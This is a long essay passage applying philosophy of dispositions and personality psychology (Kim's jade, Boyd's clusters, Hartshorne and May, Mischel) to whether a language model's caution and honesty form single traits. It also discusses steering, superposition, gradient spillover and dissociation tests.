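The most direct answer is that two dispositions are tracks of one if the same underlying structure produces both. This explains why the many ways of breaking a glass belong together, and it excludes dispositions that only happen to occur together. If separate parts of a model's weights produced its caution about chemistry and its use of semicolons, being "chemicolic" (having both traits) would not be a single disposition.

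Barton and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a shared basis is enough. They imagine a glass in which the same qualities cause both fragility and resistance to electric current. We would still distinguish its tendency to break from its tendency to block a current. They therefore count two single-track dispositions as identical only if they have the same basis, triggers and results. We cannot require the same triggers and results of the tracks of a multi-track disposition, because those tracks differ in one or the other by definition. Something else would have to explain why fragility and electrical resistance are two dispositions while attraction and repulsion form one.

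How many dispositions we count also depends on how finely we describe the basis. The whole glass is responsible for both its fragility and its resistance, so Barton and colleagues define the categorical basis more narrowly, as the particular qualities that matter for each disposition. We need to be equally careful with a language model, because all its dispositions depend on its weights. If the complete set of weights counted as the basis, every model would have exactly one trait.

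A shared basis can unite even tracks that seem unrelated. If a model learned both its chemical caution and its habit of using semicolons from the manuals of one fastidious laboratory, and a single feature of its weights now produces both, then by this criterion being chemicolic would be a single disposition after all. This result is strange but useful to an engineer, because removing the feature would remove both habits.

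Conversely, a single track may have more than one basis. Barton and colleagues describe a row of dominoes in which one domino falls onto two others, either of which would knock over the last. If one of those two were removed, pushing the first domino would still topple the last by the other route. A model might likewise have two separate routes from a request about explosives to a refusal. Counting dispositions by their bases would then split even this narrow disposition in two.

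### A shared point

We might instead group behaviours by their purpose. Ryle's common "hook", which for caution is harm, would exclude the semicolons. This captures much of what people mean by a character trait. We usually think of honesty as more than making true statements, because an honest person values not deceiving others.

It also helps with people whose conduct is uneven. A woman might return excess change and declare every penny of her income, but tell her friends she is fine when she is miserable. If the point of honesty is to avoid deceiving people, she has only part of the trait. But she may tell the truth about money only because she cares about what belongs to whom and thinks lying about money would be a kind of theft. Her conduct about money would then belong with keeping promises and repaying debts, and would have little to do with candour.

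It is difficult to use a shared purpose to decide whether two behaviours belong to one disposition, because we can nearly always find a purpose broad enough to cover both. Honesty and caution both help to make an assistant trustworthy, and using semicolons may too, if they make its explanations clearer. The common idea that a disposition is directed towards its manifestation, which Friend and Kimpton-Nye call a platitude, doesn't help either, because a fragile glass is directed towards breaking in this sense without having any purpose in breaking.

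The shared purpose may also be the developers' rather than the model's. Developers could train four unrelated habits into a model because each one prevents harm, but the habits would then share a purpose only as a smoke alarm and a stair rail do. If the purpose unites the behaviours inside the model, they should depend on it. A model that asks about files because deleting them could cause harm should ask less often once it knows that a backup exists, and it should find other precautions if it cannot ask. A model that has only learned to ask before deleting files would keep asking even when it knows about the backup.

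### Tracks that vary together

Perhaps two tracks belong to one trait if they reliably strengthen and weaken together. Someone who can only observe behaviour can apply this test, because it requires no knowledge of inner structure and no judgement about purposes.

Two kinds of honesty can vary together even if a person has much more of one than the other. The woman who is honest about money is not very candid with her friends, but this does not show that the two vary independently. If a religious conversion made her both more scrupulous about money and more candid with her friends, and a cynical new employer made her less so in both respects, that would be some reason to think the two kinds of honesty were connected. Her low level of candour might have a separate cause, such as a fear of burdening people.

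The criterion also depends on whether we compare different models or retrain a single one, since behaviours that correlate across models may change independently when we retrain one. For example, caution about chemicals and the use of semicolons might be strongly correlated among this year's models only because one company sells many versions of a model with both habits.

Even a perfect correlation between tracks would need an explanation. If two clocks always show the same time, one may control the other, both may receive the same radio signal, or each may be accurate on its own. What happens when someone moves the hands of one clock depends on which explanation is right. The fact that tracks vary together is therefore more useful as evidence that they belong to one trait than as an explanation of what makes them belong to it.

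### Jade and what one track tells us about another

People who attribute a trait usually want to predict behaviour they have not yet seen. This suggests counting two tracks as parts of one disposition if observing one justifies expectations about the other. Jaegwon Kim's *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) uses the example of jade to explain how such an inference can fail.

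Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures, though people once thought it was one. Suppose that millions of jade samples have all turned out to be green. (Real jade also comes in other colours.) We would take "jade is green" to be very well supported. If we then learned that every sample was jadeite, we would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about the colour of nephrite.

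"Jade is green" still has some of the marks of a law. Kim notes that it supports the conditional "if this were jade, it would be green", because in his example jadeite and nephrite are both green by law. But it lacks projectibility, which means that observed cases don't support the claim for new ones. So a set of conditionals can be true of everything with a certain name even though finding some of them true gives us no reason to expect the rest to be true.

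Kim also shows why evidence about one kind does not automatically support claims about a combination of kinds that includes it. Suppose every piece of copper we have tested conducts electricity. Each piece is also an instance of the claim "everything that is copper or rubber conducts electricity". If our tests supported this broader claim, they would also support its consequences, including the claim that rubber conducts electricity. We could then confirm claims about rubber by testing only copper.

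A description with several parts joined by "or" may still pick out a single kind. We can describe every emerald as "an African emerald or a non-African emerald", and African emeralds still give us evidence about the others. According to Kim, this is because emeralds from different places are similar in the way that matters, whereas jadeite and nephrite are not. The example of green and grue shows the same thing.

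Suppose a developer runs a thousand tests of caution, all of them requests about dangerous chemistry, and the model passes every one. If the model's caution is a single disposition, as emerald is a single mineral, the results are also evidence about how it will treat files. But if "caution" covers several separate dispositions, as "jade" covers both jadeite and nephrite, the shared name does not make evidence about one into evidence about another.

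For minerals, Kim traces the necessary similarity to microstructure, because we believe microstructure determines a mineral's other properties. He takes the same view of mental states. If pain had very different physical bases in humans and Martians, he argues, a law about pain confirmed in humans would give us no reason to expect it to hold for Martians. He concludes that pain could not then be a scientific kind. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed* (1993), rejects this conclusion, which would undermine a widespread assumption in the philosophy of mind.

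Inference between tracks could be reasonable even without a shared microstructure. Suppose a jeweller buys only green stones, whether jadeite or nephrite. After seeing fifty pieces of green jadeite in her shop, we would have good reason to expect her nephrite to be green too, because her taste determines which stones of either mineral she buys. The inference would fail for jade still in the ground, where her taste has no influence. Similarly, a common training process might justify some inferences between tracks with separate bases.

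Support for induction is probably the criterion that matters most to people who test models, and it usefully comes in degrees. But it does not explain why one behavior is evidence about another. If a model's refusals are good evidence about how it handles file deletion, there must be a shared basis or some other connection between the two.

### Close enough to a stereotype

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view does not require any such connection. He developed it for belief and later extended it to other attitudes, which he compared to personality traits. On this view, having a belief or trait means matching its stereotype closely enough, where the stereotype is the set of dispositions that people associate with it. The stereotype of an honest person includes returning excess change, admitting mistakes and feeling uncomfortable about lying. Some people will match it so unevenly that neither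 "honest" nor "dishonest" is right.

This is a sensible way to describe the woman who is honest about money but not about feelings. Once we say where she fits the stereotype and where she departs from it, there may be no further fact about whether she is *really* honest. The view also explains why we have no ordinary word for being chemicolic, since people don't generally associate caution about chemistry with semicolons.

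Treating a belief as a pattern of dispositions has a further advantage if the mind is less unified than we suppose. *A Defence of Dispositionalism* (Owens 2014) discusses patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had largely disconnected. When experimenters showed a picture only to the right hemisphere, the patient could draw the object with the left hand but denied having seen anything. No single internal state was producing both the speech and the drawing. Owens also cites Stephen Stich's suggestion that an ordinary mind might keep "two sets of books", one for what people say and one for what they do. Discovering this would threaten to show that people have no beliefs, if having a belief required a single basis for both. But if a belief requires only a pattern of dispositions, people can have beliefs whatever internal mechanisms produce that pattern.

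Owens accepts that mental states are patterns of dispositions but rejects the stereotypes. He thinks a statement about someone's mind helps describe their overall dispositional profile, including how they act, think and feel, rather than asserting that they match a separate stereotype for each state. This approach seems well suited to uneven characters, because "scrupulous about money, evasive about feelings" is more informative than a verdict on whether someone is honest.

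We can use either approach to decide when to call a model cautious, but neither lets us predict its behaviour on a track we have not tested. A model could match most of the stereotype because of one mechanism or forty. If we used the rest of the stereotype to predict its behaviour, we would be assuming that habits that go together in humans also go together in models.

### Clusters that something holds together

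The philosopher of science Richard Boyd developed an account, partly with biological species in mind, that falls between a single shared basis and a mere stereotype. Robins tend to share a body shape, a song and a way of nesting. None of these features is essential, since a mute robin is still a robin, and no single structure in the bird produces them all. They tend to occur together because robins interbreed, descend from common ancestors and live in similar conditions. Boyd calls such a kind a homeostatic property cluster because the cluster tends to keep itself together, much as a body tends to keep its temperature steady.

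Two sorts of process can keep a cluster of properties together. One property can directly make another more likely. A person who tells the truth about money has fewer secrets to protect, so she may find it easier to be open about other things. A common cause can also maintain several properties that don't directly affect each other, as when strict parents teach a child both to return borrowed money and to admit when she is upset. The woman who is honest only about money would be an imperfect member of the cluster, and we could ask which of these processes had failed in her case.

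A clustered trait is a cluster in Boyd's sense, and his account gives a better answer to Choi than any of the four criteria alone. Tracks belong to one trait if some process tends to keep them together. This process makes them vary together and makes evidence about one relevant to another. A shared basis is then the special case in which the connection is as tight as possible.

Boyd's account also has a weakness, because almost any correlation has some cause. If a model learned both its caution about chemistry and its use of semicolons from the same manuals, a process brought them together. We can reply that this process is fragile, since replacing a few documents would separate the two habits, whereas a robin's habits persist across many generations and environments. But persistence comes in degrees, and Boyd's account gives no exact point at which a coincidence of training becomes a trait.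 It is probably better to ask how wide a range of changes a cluster survives.

The process also determines how far a cluster should extend. If a model's cautious habits go together only because graders rewarded each of them, its caution should cover the sorts of behaviour graders saw, and may stop there. If the model has learned the persona of a careful professional, it should also take precautions in situations no grader considered, provided such a professional would recognise the danger. If all its caution depends on one internal estimate of harm, it should be cautious wherever that estimate is high, even where no professional would see reason for concern.

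## One basis or several in the weights

When two of a model's habits reliably go together, they may have one cause inside the model or several. To find out which, we need to know how a disposition relates to its basis, and whether each disposition has exactly one basis. Philosophers have mostly discussed this with examples such as glass and cloth, but most of what they found also applies to neural networks.

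### Is a disposition identical to its basis?

David Armstrong thought that a disposition is the same thing as its basis, and called the difference between them "a verbal distinction that cuts no ontological ice". He argued that brittleness is, by definition, whatever property of a glass makes it break when something strikes it. Investigation shows that the bonds between the molecules do this, so the glass's brittleness is a property of those bonds. Armstrong compared this with genes, as Kistler describes in *The Material Mind*. Genes are by definition the things chiefly responsible for passing on hereditary characteristics, and stretches of DNA turned out to do that, so genes are stretches of DNA.

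In *Three theses about dispositions*, Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982) accepted that every disposition must have a causal basis but argued that a disposition is always distinct from its basis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of their arguments is that some things are fragile because their atoms are irregularly arranged, and others because the bonds between their molecules are weak. If fragility were identical to each of these bases, the bases would have to be identical to each other, and they are not. Friend and Kimpton-Nye sympathise with this argument, and point out that things other than opioids can also make us sleepy.

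Prior and Jackson developed this argument into the view that fragility is the property of having some property or other that makes a thing break when struck. A glass and a biscuit can share that property even if they have no relevant molecular features in common.

Stephen Mumford proposed a compromise in which a particular glass's fragility is identical to that glass's structure, and a particular biscuit's fragility to that biscuit's structure, but fragility in general is not identical to any structure. This avoids the objection that different things can have different bases for the same disposition. It has more trouble if one object has two bases for the same disposition, since the disposition can't be identical to both.

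If a glass's fragility is distinct from its molecular bonds, and those bonds and the blow are enough to break it, then the fragility seems to do nothing. Prior and colleagues accepted this awkward consequence as their third thesis. Jonathan Schaffer replied that an effect can have more causes than it needs. When a big rock goes through a window, each half of the rock would have been enough to break it, but we don't conclude that either half did nothing.

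No experiment on a language model will settle this dispute, because both sides expect a model to lose its caution if someone removes the basis of that caution. They disagree about how to count dispositions. If each disposition is identical to its basis, a model's tendency to refuse and its tendency to hedge are one disposition whenever they share a basis. If dispositions are distinct from their bases, the two tendencies could share a basis and still be two dispositions. It is safer to count dispositions and bases separately, since a researcher can then report that several behaviours share a basis without having to claim that they are all the same behaviour.

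### Why the numbers need not match

Metals are a good example of one basis with several dispositions. Some of a metal's electrons move freely through it. They carry charge and energy, so the metal conducts electricity and heat, and their response to light makes it opaque and shiny. Because both kinds of conduction depend mainly on these electrons, anything that obstructs them should weaken both. For example, adding zinc to copper to make ordinary brass reduces its electrical and thermal conductivity to a little over a quarter of their original values.

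Kistler gives the example of electric charge. A charged object is disposed to feel a force in an electric field, to attract objects with the opposite charge, to feel a force when it moves through a magnetic field, and to act as a small magnet when it travels in a circle. Nothing has one of these dispositions without the others. Kistler argues that we can assume that such inseparable dispositions have a common causal basis, because otherwise it would be a brute fact that they always occur together. He also argues that charge can't just be the sum of the four. If physicists had known about only three and then discovered the fourth, they would have learned something new about charge, which would be impossible if "charge" had meant only those three.

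The same disposition can have different bases in different things. In copper, free electrons carry both heat and electricity. Diamond has almost no free electrons and hardly conducts electricity, but it conducts heat several times better than copper, through vibrations of its atoms. Similarly, two companies' models might be equally cautious for different reasons, so finding that refusing and hedging share a basis in one model would not show that they do in the other.

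As the row of dominoes showed, an object may also have more than one basis for the same disposition. The philosopher J. L. Mackie pointed out that cloth can absorb water both in its fibres and in the spaces between them. Weaving the same fibres more tightly would reduce how much water the spaces hold without changing how much the fibres absorb.

To count the bases in such a case, we have to ask which parts depend on each other. In many cars, pressing the brake pedal pushes fluid through pipes to the brakes, while pulling the handbrake tightens a cable that works the rear brakes. The pedal, fluid and pipes belong to one basis, since none of them would stop the car without the others. The cable belongs to a second. But the fluid and the cable may move the same rear brake pads, so the two bases partly overlap. Whether the car has one basis for stopping or two has no single correct answer, and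 describing which parts do what is more informative.

In genetics, a gene is pleiotropic if it affects several characteristics, and a characteristic is polygenic if several genes affect it. The philosopher George Molnar applied these terms to causal powers and their effects, since one power can contribute to many effects and one effect usually comes from many powers. If we extend the terms to bases, the free electrons of copper are a pleiotropic basis and the absorbency of cloth is a polygenic disposition. A disposition can also be polygenic while its bases are pleiotropic. For example, a model's refusals might depend on five structures, each of which also affects its hedging, its tone and the length of its answers.

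### What could count as one basis in a network

The most literal candidate for the basis of a model's trait is a set of weights. Researchers could look for the smallest set that removes the trait when reset to its values from before post-training. The answer would depend on how much of the trait has to disappear, because many weights may each contribute a little. It would also depend on details that don't affect behaviour. In parts of a typical model, one can double the weights leading into a group of components, halve the weights leading out, and get exactly the same responses, so the individual values matter less than their combined effect.

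Another candidate is a circuit, a group of components and connections that carries out some step of the computation. One circuit might detect that a request is dangerous, and another might then produce a refusal. A circuit is closer to what we usually mean by a mechanism than a list of weights is, because describing a circuit includes explaining how its parts work together. But circuits overlap, and researchers still have to decide where each one ends.

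The remaining candidates are in the activations. One is a direction, which might carry the single estimate of harm that unified caution would depend on. Another is a subspace, the set of all combinations of several directions, as a plane contains all combinations of "north" and "east". Suppose a model represents harm to the user along one direction and harm to other people along another. Its referrals to doctors might depend mostly on the first and its refusals mostly on the second. Both behaviours would then depend on the same plane, but they could still use perpendicular directions within it and vary independently, so the shared plane would be weak evidence that the model's caution is unified.

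Kistler's main criticism of Armstrong helps in choosing between these candidates. Armstrong assumed that the property that causes a disposition's manifestations must be microscopic. Kistler thinks he confused two meanings of "basis". The causal basis is the property responsible for the manifestations, and it may belong to the object as a whole. The reduction basis is the collection of smaller parts whose properties explain why the object has that property. Kistler's example is colour vision. Psychologists inferred from people's similarity judgements that we represent colours in something like a circle, with violet next to red, and they could use this to explain the judgements before anyone had found the neurons involved.

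So the basis of a model's caution could be a property of its weights taken together, such as their producing an accurate estimate of harm, even if that takes thousands of scattered weights. Counting this as one causal basis with many parts is reasonable if the parts work only together, like the pedal and the brake fluid. But if different groups of weights could each produce caution alone, counting them as one basis would hide the fact that there are several.

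### Why a shared direction is not a shared basis

Imagine a model that has an "alarm" direction in its activations. Its position along this direction is

alarm = 3*E* + 2*F*

where *E* is 1 if the user asks about explosives and 0 otherwise, and *F* is 1 if the model is about to delete files and 0 otherwise. The numbers 3 and 2 are weights. Whenever the alarm is above 1, the model takes a precaution, either by refusing or by asking for confirmation.

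Steering the model by subtracting 4 from the alarm stops both precautions, since 3 becomes −1 and 2 becomes −2. This doesn't show that they have the same basis, because changing the weight 3 to 0 would make the model explain explosives while still asking about files. The two behaviours share the process from the alarm onwards but have separate weights before it. Whether fine-tuning moves them together depends on which of these weights it changes.

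The reverse can also happen. A single component might detect that the user is a beginner and add to two perpendicular directions, one leading to hedging and the other to recommending a professional. Steering along either direction would change only one behaviour, but damaging the component would weaken both. Steering can therefore separate two behaviours that have largely the same basis in the weights.

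Counting is harder still because networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions. A 4,000-dimensional space can hold at most 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Storing features along such overlapping directions is called superposition.

The simplest case has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. The network measures how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. The dot product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. For two directions of length 1, it is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular, −0.5 if they are 120 degrees apart and −1 if they are opposite. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the network can get the right answer by treating negative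 readings as zero. If the first two are both present at strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together.

Superposition means that two unrelated traits can interfere with each other. If the directions for caution and formality have a dot product of 0.1, pushing the activations 10 units towards caution also moves them 1 unit towards formality. They overlap because the model represents more features than it has dimensions, not because its computation requires a connection between them. Superposition also means that a direction calculated from average activations may combine several features that happened to be common in the examples. Tools that separate activations into features don't remove this ambiguity, because researchers usually choose the number of features. With a small number, "caution" may appear as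 one feature, and with a larger number it may split into caution about chemicals, caution about medicine and so on.

### How raising one trait changes another

We can partly predict how traits change together without knowing where their bases are. Let *A* and *B* be a model's scores on two traits, such as caution and honesty, and suppose each score varies smoothly as the weights change. The gradient of *A*, written *a*, lists for each weight the rate at which *A* changes as that weight increases. Let *b* be the gradient of *B*.

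To raise *A* as efficiently as possible with a small change, training moves the weights a little way along *a*. If the step size is η, a small positive number, then

change in weights = η*a*

For a small enough change, the effect on any score is the sum, over all the weights, of the change in each weight multiplied by that score's rate of change. This is the dot product of the change in weights with the score's gradient, so

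change in *A* ≈ η(*a* · *a*)

change in *B* ≈ η(*a* · *b*)

The second line gives the spillover. It is a first-order estimate, which means that it treats the gradients as constant over the step.

Suppose a model has only two weights, whose effects on caution are *a* = (1, 0) and on honesty are *b* = (0.6, 0.8). Only the first weight affects caution, while both affect honesty. With a step size of 0.01, training for caution alone changes the weights by (0.01, 0). This raises caution by 0.01 and honesty by 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006.

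If *b* were (0, 1) instead, the gradients would be perpendicular, their dot product would be 0, and honesty would not change. If *b* were (−0.6, 0.8), honesty would fall by 0.006.

Two traits can have perpendicular gradients even when both depend on the same weights. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Raising the first trait along its gradient increases both weights equally, and their effects on the second trait cancel out. Zero spillover therefore shows only that a particular small change leaves the other trait alone, not that the traits have different bases. A large dot product doesn't prove that they have the same basis either, since two separate mechanisms may both depend on some general feature of the model, such as how long its answers are.

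The estimate predicts the same spillover in each direction because a dot product doesn't depend on the order of the two lists. In the first example, training for honesty instead changes the weights by 0.01 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.006, 0.008). Honesty rises by 0.006 × 0.6 + 0.008 × 0.8 = 0.01, and caution rises by 0.006, the same amount honesty rose before.

This symmetry holds when the step sizes are equal, but not necessarily when the trained traits improve by equal amounts. Suppose honesty is much more sensitive to the weights, so that *b* = (3, 4). A step of 0.01 for caution raises caution by 0.01 and honesty by 0.03. A step of the same size for honesty raises honesty by 0.25 and caution by 0.03. Both spillovers are 0.03, but if developers trained each trait until its own score had risen by 0.1, training for caution would raise honesty by about 0.3, while training for honesty would raise caution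 by only 0.012.

### What breaks the symmetry

In practice, developers often train a model to reproduce demonstrations (example answers). Each training step then follows the gradient of the probability of those answers rather than the gradient of the trait score. Suppose that demonstrations of caution move the weights along (1, 0.5), because the people who wrote them were also careful about facts. Suppose also that demonstrations of honesty move the weights exactly along the honesty gradient, (0.6, 0.8). With the original gradients and a step size of 0.01, the caution demonstrations raise honesty by 0.01 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.01, and the honesty demonstrations raise caution by 0.006. Reinforcement learning that rewards the trait score comes closer to what the derivation assumes, at least if training and testing use the same score.

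Large steps break the symmetry because gradients change as the weights do. Suppose the two weights are *x* and *y*, caution is *x*, and honesty is 0.6*x* + 0.8*y* + *x*². At *x* = *y* = 0 the gradients are the same as before, and the *x*² term hardly matters for a step of 0.01. But with a step size of 1, training for caution raises honesty by 1.6, while training for honesty raises caution by 0.6.

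Most language models are also trained with adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step for each weight according to its gradients so far. Adam, the best known, takes a first step that moves every weight with a non-zero gradient by about the same amount, whatever the gradient's size. In the original example, its first step for caution would be about (0.01, 0), which raises honesty by 0.006. Its first step for honesty would be about (0.01, 0.01), which raises caution by 0.01.

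Scores near their limits can also hide the effects of training. If a model already gives honest answers to 99 per cent of the test questions, training it to be more cautious can raise its honesty score by at most one point. Training it on demonstrations of honesty can still change its weights considerably, and may raise its caution score by twenty points if there is room. Someone who looked only at the scores might conclude that honesty affects caution but not the reverse.

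An asymmetry between two traits is weak evidence about how their bases are arranged, because many ordinary features of training can produce it. In particular, the asymmetry doesn't show that one trait is more fundamental than the other.

### What it would mean to separate two behaviours

If two behaviours depend on exactly the same basis, it should be difficult to change one without the other. Researchers look for cases where this happens. Neuropsychologists, who study such cases in patients with brain damage, call them dissociations. In a single dissociation, an intervention weakens one behaviour and leaves the other intact. A double dissociation also requires a second intervention that weakens the other behaviour and leaves the first intact.

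A single dissociation is only weak evidence that two behaviours have separate bases in the weights. Suppose a model has one internal estimate of harm, and that it refuses requests when the estimate is at least 5 and asks for confirmation when it is at least 2. In some test cases the estimate is 6, so the model does both as appropriate. An intervention that lowers every estimate by 2 brings it to 4, so the model stops refusing but still asks for confirmation. Both behaviours depend on the same estimate, but the intervention stops only refusal because refusal has the higher threshold.

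A double dissociation rules out this explanation. If the model refuses only when its estimate is at least 5, and asks only when it is at least 2, no change in the estimate can stop it asking while it still refuses. So if a second intervention stops the asking but not the refusing, each behaviour must depend on something the other doesn't.

Two behaviours that can be disrupted separately may still share much of their mechanism. Cutting a car's handbrake cable leaves the brake pedal working, and draining the brake fluid leaves the handbrake working, even though both may press the same pads. Likewise, one part of a model may estimate harm while separate parts turn that estimate into refusals and questions. Intervening on those separate parts would produce a perfect double dissociation but reveal nothing about the shared estimate. To find it, researchers would also need an intervention that weakens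 both behaviours, and a check that it had not simply made the model worse at everything.

Disabling an existing part of a model gives better evidence of how the model worked before than fine-tuning does. If a model is fine-tuned to stop asking about files but still refuses dangerous requests, the training might have removed part of the basis for asking. But it might instead have added a new habit that overrides the old one, much as packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking. In that case the training would have created a difference between the two behaviors rather than exposed one that was already there.

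Two behaviours may move together because the same training answers display both, as when accurate answers also recommend a doctor. Suppose the gradients for caution and honesty are perpendicular, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that training on either score alone would leave the other unchanged. Training on answers that are both cautious and honest may still move the weights by (0.01, 0.01), which would raise both scores by 0.01. Researchers could test for this by training the model on cautious answers that are no more honest than its usual ones and checking whether honesty still rises.

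One behaviour can also make another more likely, as in Boyd's clusters. When a model asks whether it may delete a file, the question stays in its context and may make it more careful for the rest of the task. Training it to ask would then increase its other precautions, even if asking and those precautions had entirely separate bases in the weights.

This also limits how far Kistler's argument about electric charge applies to a model. The dispositions of charged objects are inseparable in every case physicists have examined, and the objects did not learn them from a common set of examples. Two traits rising together in a few training runs is much weaker evidence that they share a basis.

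## How personality psychology arranges traits in levels

Psychologists have argued since the 1920s about whether people's honest or careful acts come from broad traits or from many narrow habits. The argument began with tests of schoolchildren, and much of the statistical vocabulary that researchers now apply to language models comes from it.

### Honesty in the classroom

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May (1928) gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal when nobody seemed to be checking. In one test, the researchers secretly recorded the children's answers and later had the children mark their own papers from a key, so any altered answer was evidence of cheating. In another, the children had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, which is so hard that a very high score almost certainly meant the child had peeped. The researchers also let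 children record their own results in athletic contests, and handed out puzzles that came with coins to see who would keep the money.

If one strong trait of honesty lay behind all this behaviour, a child who resisted one temptation should usually have resisted the others. But tests of different kinds had an average correlation of only a little over 0.2, where 0 means no relationship between two scores and 1 means a perfect one. Tests that used the same method correlated more strongly. In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character*, the philosopher John Doris (2002) quotes Hartshorne and May's conclusion that honesty is not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation".

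Walter Mischel (1968) reviewed these and many later findings in *Personality and Assessment*. Measures of a person's traits rarely correlated above about 0.3 with what the person did in a particular situation. At 0.3, a trait measure accounts for 9 per cent (0.3 squared) of the variation in behaviour. Mischel called the usual conception of broad traits "untenable".

### Averages and single acts

Seymour Epstein replied that one act is a poor measure of character, just as one question is a poor test of someone's knowledge of history. Mood, luck and the details of the occasion affect every act, but their effects tend to cancel out in an average. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* describes his 1979 finding that, for several kinds of behaviour, measurements become more reliable as researchers average over more occasions.

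Simple arithmetic explains the size of this effect. Suppose that every pair of honesty tests correlates at *r*. The average of *k* tests then correlates with the average of *k* different tests at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.23, the formula gives a reliability of 0.60 for the average of 5 tests, 0.75 for 10 and 0.86 for 20. So a long, varied test can rank children by honesty quite reliably, even though the weak correlations between single tests made honesty seem not to be a real trait.

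Averaging helps much less in predicting a single act. On the same assumptions, the average of 10 tests correlates with one further test at about 0.42, and even the average of infinitely many tests would correlate at only √0.23, or about 0.48. Mischel was mostly concerned with particular acts and Epstein with averages, so both were largely right.

The effect of averaging also depends on what is averaged. Mischel and Peake (1982) observed several forms of conscientiousness in college students, such as punctuality and tidiness, and averaged each form over repeated occasions. Scores for the same behaviour at different times correlated at about 0.65, but scores for different behaviours correlated at only about 0.13. Punctual students tended to stay punctual, but they were hardly more likely than others to have a tidy room. Similarly, running the same 20 prompts through a model ten times gives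 a more precise score for those prompts but doesn't show how far the behaviour extends beyond them.

### Stable patterns of change

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) quotes Mischel's complaint that readers had widely misread his book as denying that people have stable personalities. He and his colleagues later recorded how aggressively each child at a summer treatment camp behaved in different situations, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them.

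Suppose one child responds aggressively to 8 out of 10 teasings and 2 out of 10 warnings, and another does the reverse. Their averages are the same, as were the two models' scores on the caution test. But if each child shows the same pattern in the second half of the summer as in the first, the pattern is a stable feature of that child. In a 1995 paper in *Psychological Review*, Mischel and Shoda call this pattern a behavioural signature. It consists of conditionals of the form "if this happens, she does that", much like the tracks of a multi-track disposition.

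Mischel and Shoda explain these signatures with a network of mental states, including a person's expectations, feelings, goals and ways of interpreting events. Features of a situation activate some of these states, which activate or suppress others until behaviour results. The same network can therefore produce different behaviour in different situations.

What matters is which features of a situation mean something to the person. In the encyclopedia's example, a man may respond to criticism in the same defensive way at the office and at the bowling alley, although an observer would treat these as different situations. A test designer might make a similar mistake with a language model by putting deleting files and sending emails in separate categories, when the model treats them alike because neither can easily be undone.

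The psychologist John Johnson objected in 1999 that the theory mostly gives new names to beliefs, desires and abilities. The theory also leaves open how broad traits are. The encyclopedia notes that a cluster of connected mental states might be active in many kinds of situation or only in a narrow range, and that only evidence can show which.

### Local traits and their critics

Doris accepts that people behave much the same way when much the same situation recurs. He denies that most people have traits that appear reliably across very different situations, including unfavourable ones. He also denies that having one good trait makes a person much more likely to have others. He thinks people mostly have "local" traits, which may be so narrow that someone regularly helps in one situation and regularly fails to help in another that looks very similar.

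Part of his evidence comes from experiments in which a small change in circumstances has a large effect on behaviour. In one, people heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70 per cent tried to help, compared with 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise. In another, 88 per cent of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped to pick up dropped papers, compared with 4 per cent of those who had not. Later researchers had trouble replicating the dime result.

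These experiments are weaker evidence for local traits than they may seem, because each compares different groups of people in different situations. The stranger's indifference could make almost everyone less helpful while the most compassionate people remain the most likely to help. Hartshorne and May's study bears more directly on the question because they tested the same children repeatedly.

In *Errors about errors* (2002), Gopal Sreenivasan accepts the experimental data but argues that the situations did not adequately test anyone's character. One difficulty is that the experimenter decides what counts as honest. A child who pockets a coin from an empty room may sincerely believe that finders are keepers, and could be behaving consistently by their own standards.

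Other defenders of broad traits accept that most people are not reliably compassionate. The encyclopedia describes Christian Miller's view that most people have broad "mixed" traits, made up of some morally good dispositions and some bad ones. Someone might want to relieve suffering but also dread embarrassment, so they help when alone but hesitate beside a calm stranger. We would call this inconsistent if we were looking for compassion, but the same combination of motives would affect the person's behaviour in almost every situation. A broad trait that we have no word for can therefore look like a set of narrow habits.

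Doris does not specify how narrow a local trait should be, according to a review of *Lack of Character* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. A man who is honest at work but not at home might have workplace honesty, or only honesty about financial disclosure. Personality psychologists do not have to choose one width, because they describe traits at several levels at once.

### From single habits to broad traits

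*50 Facets of a Trait* traces this idea to Hans Eysenck, who proposed in 1947 that behaviour could be summarised as specific responses, habits, traits and types. The best-known modern scheme has five broad traits, often called the Big Five or domains: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative feelings).

Caution falls mostly under conscientiousness, which covers being hard-working, organised, dependable and careful. Colin DeYoung and his colleagues divide each domain into two "aspects", which for conscientiousness are industriousness and orderliness. The widely used NEO questionnaires instead divide conscientiousness into six facets. One of these, deliberation, is the tendency to think before acting, which is close to what we ordinarily mean by caution. Deliberation covers narrower habits, such as considering the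 consequences of a decision or reading a contract before signing. René Mõttus and others call traits at this level "nuances".

The levels come from different questionnaires and do not fit together exactly. For example, deliberation could belong under either industriousness or orderliness. Honesty is even harder to place. In the NEO questionnaires, straightforwardness is a facet of agreeableness, while the rival HEXACO scheme makes "honesty-humility" a sixth domain. So whether honesty is a broad trait or part of another one depends partly on which questionnaire a psychologist uses.

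Nuances seem to capture something about personality beyond the facets they help to measure. Mõttus and colleagues tested this in a 2014 paper on self/informant agreement. They compared people's descriptions of themselves with descriptions by others who knew them, after statistically separating the three levels. The average correlation was 0.49 for domains, 0.56 for what was specific to each facet, and 0.15 for what was left in each single item. Although the item correlations were low on average, 88 per cent of them were statistically significant, which would be unlikely if what was left were pure noise.

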